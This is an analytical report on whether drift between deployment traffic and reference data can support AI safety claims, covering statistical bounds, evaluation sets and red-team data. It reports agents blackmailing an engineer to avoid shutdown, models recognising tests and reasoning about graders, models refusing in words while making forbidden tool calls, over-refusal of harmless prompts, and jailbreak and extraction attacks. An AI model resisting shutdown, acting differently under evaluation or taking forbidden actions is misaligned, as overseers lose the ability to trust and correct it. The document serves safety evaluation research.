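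The developer must also recognise failures. If a judge, whether a person or a model, catches only 80% of harmful answers and misses them evenly across classes, then 3,000 tests with no detected failures give a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.10%. If the judge misses every failure in one language, the tests in that language provide no evidence of safety there. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a model as judge and acknowledges that such judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that they miss. The paper also finds that a seemingly safe model can have a small probability of giving a harmful answer to a prompt, too small to show up in a few tries but large enough to matter across a whole deployment.

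Test results are also often not independent, because benchmark authors write many variants of one template and a model that handles one variant tends to handle the others. Kaur estimates the equivalent number of independent tests by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. Kaur presents this as a rough correction and recommends a fuller statistical model for reporting.

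Finally, the system itself has to stay the same. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) present a model of self-driving vehicle failures that applies only while neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. They consider this realistic for a truck in a mine but not yet for a car on public roads, because manufacturers upgrade cars so often. A language model that its developer updates every few weeks is more like the car. To reuse old evidence after an upgrade, Bishop and colleagues would want a convincing argument that the upgrade did not make the system less safe.

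### Updating the bound after release

When only the use changes, a developer can recompute the bound and add tests where needed. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) simulated this for self-driving cars in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*. They divided driving situations into 200 classes, started with the traffic patterns of one city and gradually moved the simulated fleet to another. After each round, they updated the class frequencies and recalculated the risk of an accident following a tyre blowout.

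The fleet needed almost no extra tests in the first city, many during the move, and fewer again as the new pattern settled. Adding a fixed number of tests each round kept the risk below the chosen limit for a while, but the risk eventually exceeded it. Adding as many tests as the recalculation required kept the risk below the limit throughout.

Haensel and colleagues use a milder measure of risk than the worst-case bound. They estimate the failure probability of a class with t clean tests as 1/(t + 2) and average over the classes. For the five-class example above, this estimate rises from 0.16% to 1.4%, compared with 0.10% to 5.1% for the worst-case bound. The average is a reasonable guide to where new tests are most useful, but it isn't an upper limit. Haensel and colleagues also assume that all situations in a class are equally likely to cause a failure.

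A developer who can't establish how use relates to the tests can instead measure failures in use. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many labels from a second model. In one experiment, a small model answered questions that became too hard for it partway through. The method significantly shortened the average time to an alarm, and a more accurate labelling model gave a tighter bound on the risk. This kind of monitoring suits fairly common failures. For rare ones, the rule of three applies again, so 300 human labels with no failures among them can't, on their own, rule out a failure rate of 1%.

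## What does drift from the post-training data show?

Post-training usually has three stages, each with its own data. Instruction examples pair a prompt with a good answer for the model to imitate. Preference comparisons pair a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. Reinforcement-learning tasks consist of a prompt and a way to score the model's reply, such as running the code it contains.

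*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists about 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3. About 14% of the instruction examples come from WildChat, and about 11% teach the model to use tools.

Post-training data is the natural reference for a claim about generalisation, because the developer relies more on that claim as traffic moves further from the post-training prompts. Unlike the pretraining corpus, this data also includes an approved answer or a score for each prompt. But an approved answer records what the developer wanted, which may differ from what the finished model does.

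### The LENS study

Seegmiller and Preum found that perplexity barely changes when usage does. They also measured how much worse a model's answers become as users' prompts drift from its post-training prompts. Their framework, LENS, starts with 479,000 English WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept the first prompt and answer from each conversation and divided these pairs in three ways.

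- By time, they cut the conversations into twelve equal blocks, which they call months. A model trained on earlier months answers prompts from a later one.
- By user group, they treated each internet address as one user and sorted users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent a day. Eight groups had enough data.
- By place, they chose nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

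Seegmiller and Preum trained three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets of 5,000 to 10,000 examples, producing 81 models. They paired each training set with test prompts from a different time, user group or place, which gave 64 settings for time, 56 for user group and 72 for place, or 192 in total.

In each setting, the shifted model was tested against a comparison model, which had the same base but was trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of prompts on which the comparison model won.

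Their most sensitive measure of distance was MAUVE, which other researchers had designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It first reduces both samples to cluster shares, P for the training prompts and Q for the new ones. It then blends the two lists in every proportion, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measures how far each list is from each blend. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Rᵢ), which is large when P has many prompts of a kind that is rare in R. Each value of λ gives one point,

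( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R_λ)) ),

where c is a fixed constant. The points trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it, which is 1 for identical samples.

In the invented example from the start, a tenth of the traffic moved from code to health. With those categories as clusters and c at its usual value of 5, MAUVE is still 0.996, so a score near 0.5 means a very large shift. Because the score is not a share of prompts, it can't replace the total variation distance in a bound on the failure rate.

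| How training and test prompts differ | MAUVE | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random splits of the same prompts scored 0.96.

### Distance did not rank the damage

Among changes of the same kind, greater distance tended to go with greater loss. Distance and loss both grew as the gap between training and test months widened. The prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts, compared with an average of 88% across places.

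The pattern does not hold across different kinds of change. The average pair of time periods also scored 0.54, but the shifted model lost only 44% there. User groups differed less than time periods did, yet their loss was twice as high.

Part of this contrast comes from the design. In the time settings, the comparison model trained on all months up to and including the test month. If the test month is month 5 and the shifted model trained on months 0 to 2, about half of the comparison model's examples come from those same three months and only a sixth come from month 5. This gives it only a small advantage over the shifted model. For user groups and places, all of the comparison model's data comes from the group or place being tested.

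User groups and places are therefore the fairer pair to compare, and MAUVE does no better on them. Their MAUVE scores are 0.61 and 0.05, but their loss rates are 87% and 88%. However, the shifted models almost never won in either case, so the loss rate may have been too close to its ceiling to show a difference.

Such lopsided results from a few thousand training examples are a little suspicious. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts, but not prompts that heavy users made by slightly varying a template, so the comparison models may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. One of the sample prompts from Paris is in French, despite the filter for English, which suggests that some of the shift between places is a change of language.

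The result for time is the most relevant to a developer who monitors one product, but it is modest. The shifted model lost 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, and a loss means only that the other answer was better. The comparisons do not measure safety, because GPT-4o judged qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and Seegmiller and Preum used a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations. LENS is good evidence that drift from post-training prompts can accompany worse answers, at least in small models with little post-training, but it does not estimate how quickly safe behaviour degrades.

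### When the model that marks the answers meets new text

Many developers use a reward model, trained on preference comparisons, to score replies during reinforcement learning. If it scores unfamiliar text inaccurately, the main model may learn the wrong behavior. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested how often an early open reward model correctly identified which of two summaries people had preferred. It was right 72.3% of the time in English, where guessing would give 50%. Translating the text into French, Spanish and German lowered accuracy to 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both.

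That reward model is old and small, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between prompts and answers still matters for the choice of reference, since a detector that compares only prompts would have missed the more damaging shift. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a related finding, in which reward models that arise implicitly from preference training lost up to 7% of their accuracy on replies written by a different model.

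### Refusals in other languages

Open safety-training data is mostly in English. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French and found that the gaps were mostly worse for languages with fewer resources. A dataset described as "14 languages, 20,000 examples" may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of those languages. If refusals depended mainly on how close a prompt is to the training data, models would be less safe in such languages.

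In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, into 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 gave no unsafe answers to the English originals but answered 13.7% of the translated requests unsafely. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS stayed at or below 0.5% in both English and translation, though GPT-OSS also refused 32% of harmless prompts with similar wording. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave fewer unsafe answers after translation, falling from 13.0% in English to 5.3%.

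Larger comparisons are just as mixed. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of models from five families in ten languages. Twenty-two were least safe in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Poor comprehension of the rarer languages does not appear to explain Grok's result, since correcting for it changed Grok's rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point.

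*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older multilingual jailbreak test on 13 models. Overall, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. The gap was 17.4 points for Llama 3.1-8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages.

So when a detector shows that users have begun to write in a new language, the developer has a reason to test harmful requests in it, but can't predict whether the model will do worse. The lack of an alarm doesn't show that the model is safe either, since Llama 3.3 was least safe in English, presumably the language closest to its post-training data.

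### From chat to tools

Agents, which act by calling software tools, are a better example of where this reference could have given a warning. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 models running as agents in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. In a longer account of the same research, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training was chat without tools. Comparing agent traffic with the safety data would have exposed the gap before anyone saw a case of blackmail.

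Other experiments show the same kind of failure on ordinary harmful requests. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of each request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools. Across five open models, 10% to 52% of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, largely because it seldom used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

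Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that a model can refuse in words while carrying out the forbidden action. All six models they tested sometimes did this, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an added instruction to check that every action was authorised, 219 cases remained; the design included about 4,500 jailbreak runs with that instruction.

A drift detector that checks only the user's message could miss this change of setting. Half of Cartagena and Teixeira's prompts describe a goal without naming any tool, and the tools are listed elsewhere in the model's input. A useful reference for agents must therefore include tool definitions and the developer's standing instructions as well as user prompts.

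Even with such a reference, distance does not reliably predict how well safety training carries over. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens (word pieces) of scenarios closely resembling the blackmail test and two similar ones, with answers that avoided the bad action. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to 3%. With about 85 million tokens of such data, it fell to about 1%.

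Anthropic then tried 3 million tokens of ordinary chat in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This data was much less like the test, since the model had no tools and faced no dilemma itself, but it produced the same improvement as the 85 million tokens and better results on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In another experiment, Anthropic first trained a model on documents about its intended values. Training on simple one-turn conversations then improved its behaviour in complex agent tasks.

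Distance from the training data still mattered for a model with narrower training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. How far safe behaviour extends seems to depend on what the training examples teach as well as how close they are to the new situation, and a drift detector measures only the closeness.

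### Curated, synthetic and mostly private

Developers choose the frequencies in post-training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how its team chose the prompts for preference training. They started with a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 examples, added or removed whole categories, and observed the effect on the model. Adding code prompts made the model worse on code benchmarks. They also capped WildChat prompts at 35% of the mix. The share of code in such a mix reflects what helped training, so it is not an estimate of how much code users will ask for.

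A test that compares frequencies will therefore raise an alarm from the first day, as it would with a web corpus. The scale factor doesn't help here, because training examples aren't tests. A developer can more usefully check whether the post-training data contains anything similar to a given prompt. A set of a few million examples is small enough to search, and prompts without a near match are good candidates for new tests.

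Much of the data is also synthetic, meaning that a model wrote the prompts. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found that preference training on real user prompts gave better results on other real prompts than training on synthetic prompts did. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that requests in WildChat were more diverse than those in two widely used preference datasets. Some of the drift from a synthetic reference will therefore come from differences between how models and people write.

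Reinforcement-learning tasks are a particularly poor sample of prompts. *WildTrace* (2026) trained versions of Olmo 3 to study the detection of training data. In its method, the model writes eight answers to each task and learns from differences in their rewards, so a task teaches it nothing if all eight earn the same reward. The task list alone doesn't show what the model learned from, so *WildTrace* had to record which tasks produced different rewards.

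One training stage can also weaken what an earlier one taught. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) trained models to answer questions by searching the web. The models still turned some harmful requests into harmless searches, as they had before, but became easier to push into harmful ones. Traffic that closely matches the instruction examples may therefore reach a model that no longer behaves as those examples taught it to. A developer could keep a separate reference for each stage, but would have to retest old behaviour after each stage.

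Outsiders can rarely measure drift from the post-training data. LeVine and colleagues built a detector that uses only the reward model's output scores, partly because developers do not always release their reward models' training data. It separated English prompts from translated ones only moderately well, correctly ranking a randomly chosen English prompt against a randomly chosen translated one 63% of the time.

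## What does drift from a safety evaluation set show?

A safety evaluation set is an attractive reference because the developer's safety evidence comes from it and the developer knows which prompts the model failed on. If deployment traffic closely resembled the evaluation set, the test results would apply to deployment almost unchanged.

Traffic rarely resembles it, so a detector with this reference will usually raise an alarm on the first day.

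### How far the tests are from traffic

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, benchmark prompts had a similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to real queries. Embeddings gave almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055.

Any narrow set would show some of this gap. A few hundred cooking questions, for example, would also resemble each other more than they resemble general traffic. More surprisingly, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a developer who swapped one for the other would measure drift from a quite different starting point. Kaur also points out that the LMSYS sample represents ordinary use, and that an attack benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks.

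Williams and colleagues provide a second measurement, from a study of whether a model can recognise a test. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked it to label each one as an evaluation or as ordinary ChatGPT use. The evaluations included tests for scheming, coding tasks impossible to solve honestly, a mathematics exam and several sets of programming problems. GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in every category of test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the production conversations.

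These percentages put a lower limit on the total variation distance. That distance equals the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so the gap for any one event can't exceed it. For the event that GPT-5.2 labels a transcript as an evaluation,

TV ≥ 0.989 − 0.054 ≈ 0.93.

The maximum distance is 1, so the two distributions hardly overlap. Five transcripts from each distribution would usually be enough to trigger an alarm. The bound given earlier adds this distance to the failure rate in testing, so it would allow a failure rate in use of 93% or more. Even if users changed their habits completely, the distance would rise by at most 0.07.

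The figure is for whole transcripts, including tool results and later turns as well as the opening prompt. The transcripts come from a mixture of alignment and capability tests, none of which is a plain list of harmful requests like HarmBench. The distance between HarmBench prompts and ChatGPT users' prompts could therefore be smaller or larger. But every category of test reached at least 98.9%, so the limit holds for any mixture of these tests.

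### When the model can tell the difference

GPT-5.2 mostly told tests from production conversations by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the production conversations that it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. If the model behaved the same way regardless of such differences, the drift alarm would still go off, but the failure rates from testing would remain valid.

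A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in deployment. Williams and colleagues looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the model. They found it in 0.12% of production conversations but in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests. Their graders also judged that it affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed production conversations.

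Suppose a developer sorts inputs by whether GPT-5.2 takes them for tests. Inputs that look like ordinary use to the model make up 94.6% of production but at most 1.1% of the tests, so the scale factor is at least 86. If 3,000 tests produced no failures, they would support a bound of about 8.6% instead of 0.10%, because only about 33 of them look like ordinary use to the model. Running more tests of the same kind may not help much. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that policy limits how much all the results together can reveal about the model's safety.

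This is the worst case, and the evidence that models behave better when tested is mixed. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same 200 HarmBench requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. These averages do not show that models behave well only for graders. The effect of framing varied greatly between models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, but most of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed no significant change.

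The open models were also much worse than GPT-5.2 at recognising tests. The best of 37 ranked a random test transcript above a random genuine one 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best score was 62% and several models did no better than chance. A developer therefore has to measure whether recognition changes its own model's behaviour, because the drift alarm doesn't show this.

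### Finding faults and estimating failures

Much of the gap between tests and traffic is deliberate. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, in which engineers look for failures so that they can fix the causes, from acceptance testing, in which they check whether the system would fail rarely enough in use. Debug testing is like a driving lesson spent repeating difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing is like a driving test on a route meant to resemble everyday driving. A system that fails often in debug testing may seldom fail in use, just as a learner who stalls on every third hill start in lessons may seldom stall on the way to work.

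In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety evaluation sets and found that 170 test for already known risks, with triggers chosen in advance, and that 143 use only isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts show how little a score on a safety evaluation set can reveal about failure rates in use. They are real user prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the prompts about violence, but Williams and colleagues found unsafe answers of that kind in only 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in production. A difference of more than a thousandfold is to be expected from a set of hard cases. The results for extremism are a bigger problem, because four successive models gave no unsafe answers to those prompts while their rates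 in production were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000, so the set did not register any of these changes.

Challenging Prompts did not reliably predict the direction of change for other kinds of content either. Across three model updates, a category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The score moved in the same direction as the production rate in seven of them. Three of the other six cases were for extremism, where the score stayed at zero.

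An unrepresentative test set can also lead engineers to the wrong design. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the search system of the Danish national encyclopedia. The system can search its articles directly, or first ask a language model to draft a hypothetical answer and then search for articles similar to the draft. A query takes 37 seconds with direct search and 96 seconds with a draft. Hussain and Nielbo had language models write test queries based on the articles and compared them with 1,000 queries from the search logs.

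More than 90% of searches with the artificial queries appeared to need help from a language model, which favours using the model on every query. With real queries, direct search found sources 72.2% of the time and only 27.8% needed help, so it makes more sense to try direct search first. The gap between 90% and 27.8% is exaggerated, because only the real-query figure was calculated on the assumption that the system calls the language model just when direct search finds nothing. On a like-for-like measure, drafting an answer first found sources for an extra 32.9% of the artificial keyword queries but only an extra 14.2% of real ones.

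One version of the artificial test set imitated the style of real users, who typed a median of 5.5 words, often a bare topic such as "human anatomy". Its queries still had a richer vocabulary than the real ones, which made direct search look worse than it was. Someone writing tests for a chatbot could make a similar mistake without noticing, though this study concerns search quality and does not show how large the effect would be for safety.

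### Looking for a tested neighbour

A developer can avoid the permanent alarm by ignoring frequencies and asking only whether each new prompt is close to something it has tested. The distance from a prompt x to its nearest test is

d(x) = min over all tests t of [1 − cos(x, t)],

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The detector flags prompts for which d(x) exceeds a threshold. If medical questions make up 10% of the tests and 1% of traffic, they raise no flags, provided each one has a close match among the tests.

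Broestl, Struever and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, use this distance to check tests for systems that answer questions from stored documents. They find the nearest test question for each passage, group the passages into clusters, and ask a language model to suggest new questions for clusters with no test nearby. A developer could do the same with logged prompts instead of passages. A cluster of prompts far from every test would be a kind of use the developer has probably never tested, which is direct evidence against a coverage claim.

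The list of untested clusters is more useful than a single score. Broestl and colleagues define basic coverage as one minus the average distance, so a small untested cluster hardly affects it. They also define a version that weights each cluster's average by the cluster's size, but this gives the overall average again, so the two scores are always equal. They describe the scores as suitable only for comparing one test set with another.

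Before computing coverage, their method discards test questions that are unlike the documents. This step would be dangerous for safety work. If traffic replaced the documents, the step could remove the tests for rare, dangerous requests, which are unlike most of what users send.

A developer who relied on HarmBench alone would also get a very large number of flags, because most ordinary prompts are unlike anything in a list of harmful requests. The developer could not safely dismiss all the harmless-looking clusters, since some benign prompts led to harmful answers in work by Ghosh and colleagues that Yu and colleagues cite. A coverage claim therefore needs tests of ordinary use as well, and a set that includes them will produce fewer flags.

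One tested neighbour is also weak evidence. By the formula for a clean run, a single passed test is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. To rule out a failure rate above 10% for a kind of prompt, the developer needs about 30 independent tests of that kind without a failure. A prompt with one tested neighbour should therefore not count as equally covered as a prompt with 30.

### Close in meaning, different in risk

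More importantly, prompts that are close together in an embedding may not carry similar risks. "How do I store bleach and ammonia safely?" and "How do I get the most gas out of bleach and ammonia?" share a topic and most of their words, but a model may handle the first well and the second badly. Zhao warns that prompts that are close in an embedding, or even equivalent in meaning, do not necessarily carry an equal risk of failure.

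Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested a related method that averages the embeddings of responses known to be safe, then scores a new response by its similarity to that average. On two datasets with human labels, Kadadekar compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, so that the score could not separate them by topic. The probability that a random safe response scored higher than a random unsafe one was between 0.457 and 0.545, depending on the dataset and the embedding model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On a third dataset, labelled by a jury of language models, the probability was 0.358 to 0.405, so unsafe responses tended to be closer to the safe average than safe ones were.

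This can happen because safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt share a topic, and the topic dominates the embedding. The average of the safe responses is a single point, so it doesn't indicate which direction leads towards unsafe ones. When Kadadekar used the difference between the safe and unsafe averages instead, the probability on the human-labelled datasets rose to between 0.588 and 0.738, so the embeddings did contain information about safety that similarity to safe examples didn't extract.

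This experiment suggests that a developer should compare each new prompt with the tests the model failed as well as those it passed, which is possible only if the model failed some. Even the improved scores were far from reliable. The experiment used responses and a single average, whereas neighbour coverage uses prompts and their nearest tests, so it does not show that neighbour coverage fails.

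The Danish study is a more direct warning, because Hussain and Nielbo tried to predict an outcome from the text of the query. They trained six classifiers to choose the best search method for each query. The best classifier closed only 2.4% of the gap between always drafting an answer first and always making the ideal choice. The worst used embeddings. Hussain and Nielbo explain that embeddings suppress small differences in wording, which provided some of the little information available about whether a direct search would succeed. Whether a search succeeds depends on what the index contains, which the query does not reveal. Similarly, whether a language model fails depends on the model as well as the prompt.

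### Reweighting the results to match use

If the claim is about a rate, the developer can correct for how often each class appears in the tests by weighting its test failure rate by that class's share of use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmark authors publish scores weighted this way, because averages that give every scenario the same weight rarely match deployment.

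Yu and colleagues, for example, took the share of requests that Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse in each category of AIR 2024, a safety benchmark built from government regulations and company policies, and multiplied it by how common that category is in WildChat.

| Category | Tests not refused | Share of WildChat | Estimated failures per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
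| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column follows from Yu and colleagues' formula. They print about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but those products are wrong and would reverse the order of the two categories. The model is worst at refusing violent requests, but by the corrected figures users would encounter unrefused sexual content about six times as often as unrefused violent content. Neither column measures severity, so a developer might still worry more about self-harm.

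With this method, the drift detector's task is to track each category's share of traffic. If the share of requests for sexual content doubled, the estimate would rise by about 901 per 100,000 prompts, whereas doubling the share of self-harm requests would add about one. The developer can then recompute the estimate instead of reacting to every alarm.

The method requires tests in every class that matters. The four categories cover only about 7% of WildChat prompts, so the sum omits any failure in the other 93%. Calculator hacking, for example, arises from ordinary questions and would not appear in the table. The extremism tests found no failures, so reweighting them still gives a rate of zero, although GPT-5.4 produced 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies. A developer who finds no failures can report an upper bound based on the number of tests, but has no useful estimate of the rate.

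The earlier condition, that the tests resemble actual use within each class, is also hard to meet. Ghosh and colleagues, whom Yu and colleagues cite, found that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play.

Besides narrowing the classes, a developer can weight each prompt separately. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) does this to predict a model's performance on a new set of coding tasks from its results on an old one. The method fits a statistical model to each set of prompts, then weights each old result by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for its prompt. This works best when the two sets overlap. When the tests and the traffic differ as much as in OpenAI's experiment, a few tests receive nearly all the weight, and the estimate depends on whether the model passed them.

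## What does drift towards or away from red-team prompts show?

A red team searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, so how often a kind of prompt appears in its data depends on how the team searched, not on how often users send such prompts. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) told 324 paid crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Nearly half the attacks were on one model, because Ganguli and colleagues needed that data to train another. Programs that generate attacks distort the mix further, since they can write thousands of variants of one idea.

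Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate doesn't estimate anything unless the threat model is stated. The threat model has to specify what counts as success, how often attackers pursue each goal, and what resources they have. Studies often leave these details vague. Without them, the frequencies of different prompts in a red-team set have no meaning outside the exercise that produced it.

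### Traffic as a mixture

Deployment traffic combines ordinary and adversarial use:

traffic = (1 − ρ) · B + ρ · A,

where B is the distribution of ordinary prompts, A is the distribution of attacks, and ρ is the share of prompts that are attacks.

Developers worry when traffic moves away from the other references, but with red-team prompts the concern is traffic moving closer, which suggests that ρ has risen. Traffic that moves further away is ambiguous, because there may be fewer attacks, ordinary use may have changed, or attackers may have found a new method. A standard drift test would again raise an alarm every day, but here that alarm would be no cause for concern.

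Even a large rise in attacks barely changes the distance between traffic and the red-team set. A mixture's mean embedding is the weighted average of its parts' mean embeddings. If the set exactly matches the attack distribution A, the maximum mean discrepancy between traffic and the set is therefore (1 − ρ) times the discrepancy between B and A, where ρ is the share of attacks and B is the distribution of all other prompts. If attacks rise from one in 10,000 prompts to one in 100, the distance falls by about 1%. An ordinary change in use, such as the start of a school term, could easily change it by more.

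Comparing traffic with ordinary prompts instead gives a distance that starts near zero and grows in proportion to ρ. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested this on attackers who send a model many queries to train a copy of it. Their detector compared windows of 1,500 queries with a reference set of ordinary ones and wrongly flagged 0.3% of clean windows. It caught every window in which attackers sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7% when they sent a tenth, and 59.0% when they sent a twentieth. The detector uses the squared distance, which is proportional to ρ², so when attackers send a twentieth of the queries it is only 1/400 of its value for pure attack traffic.

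Real attacks may be much rarer. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) assumes a deliberately conservative rate of one adversarial request in 10,000. At that rate, about 86% of 1,500-query windows would contain no attack. The test is therefore more useful on queries from one account or a few related accounts, where attacks can make up a large share of the queries.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a detector can fail when attacks get into a reference that is meant to be ordinary. With 10% attacker queries in the reference, the detector flagged 93.9% of clean windows and none of the windows with 10% attackers, because it counted that level of attack as normal.

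### More attacks or different attacks

An increase in the number of attacks and a change in their content affect safety claims differently. With f_B for the model's failure rate on ordinary prompts and f_A for its failure rate on attacks, the earlier weighted sum becomes

(1 − ρ) · f_B + ρ · f_A.

In this invented example, the model fails on one in 100,000 ordinary prompts.

| Situation | Attacks as a share of traffic | Attacks that succeed | Failures per 100,000 prompts |
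|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Ten times as many attacks | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 6.0 |
| A new, more effective attack | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 6.0 |

Both changes quadruple the failure rate, so either one requires revising a rate claim. Only the new attack directly contradicts a robustness claim, since the model withstands each of the old attacks as well as it did before. But the new attack is harder to detect, because it leaves ρ unchanged and affects only one prompt in 10,000, whereas the tenfold increase moves traffic slightly towards the red-team set.

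A developer can argue that its safeguards are robust without relying on how often particular prompts occur. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose red team tries to get help with a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each member takes to get past the safeguards and estimates whether that effort would deter people with harmful aims. The argument depends on the red team being at least as skilled and motivated as the novices it represents.

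Traffic still matters to this argument in two ways. First, the harmful requests must represent what misusers would ask for, so logged attacks on a new topic would count against the claim. Second, Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can become less effective as the pool of adversaries grows, so the developer they describe continues red teaming after release. A rise in ρ is therefore a reason to search harder for weaknesses, even if every logged attack failed.

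### Recognising a new kind of attack

To find changes in A, a developer can filter out ordinary prompts and compare the remaining attacks with known ones. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a detector that raises an alarm only if no known attack method explains a stream of attack prompts, so a switch from one known method to another should not set it off.

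The detector uses the target model's internal representation of each prompt. For each known method, it computes the share of that method's saved prompts that are at least as unusual for the method as the new prompt. A small share is evidence that the new prompt did not come from that method. The detector averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-fitting known method fits badly three times in a row.

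Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods by treating each in turn as unknown. Each test stream had 1,000 attack prompts and switched to the unknown method halfway through. The detector caught 46% of the switches, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream caught 65%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known method. Detection depended almost entirely on how far the unknown method was from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods.

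These are good results for a difficult problem, but the streams contained only attacks, with 500 in a row from the new method. In real traffic, someone must first separate the attacks from ordinary prompts, and a filter trained on old attacks may miss the new ones.

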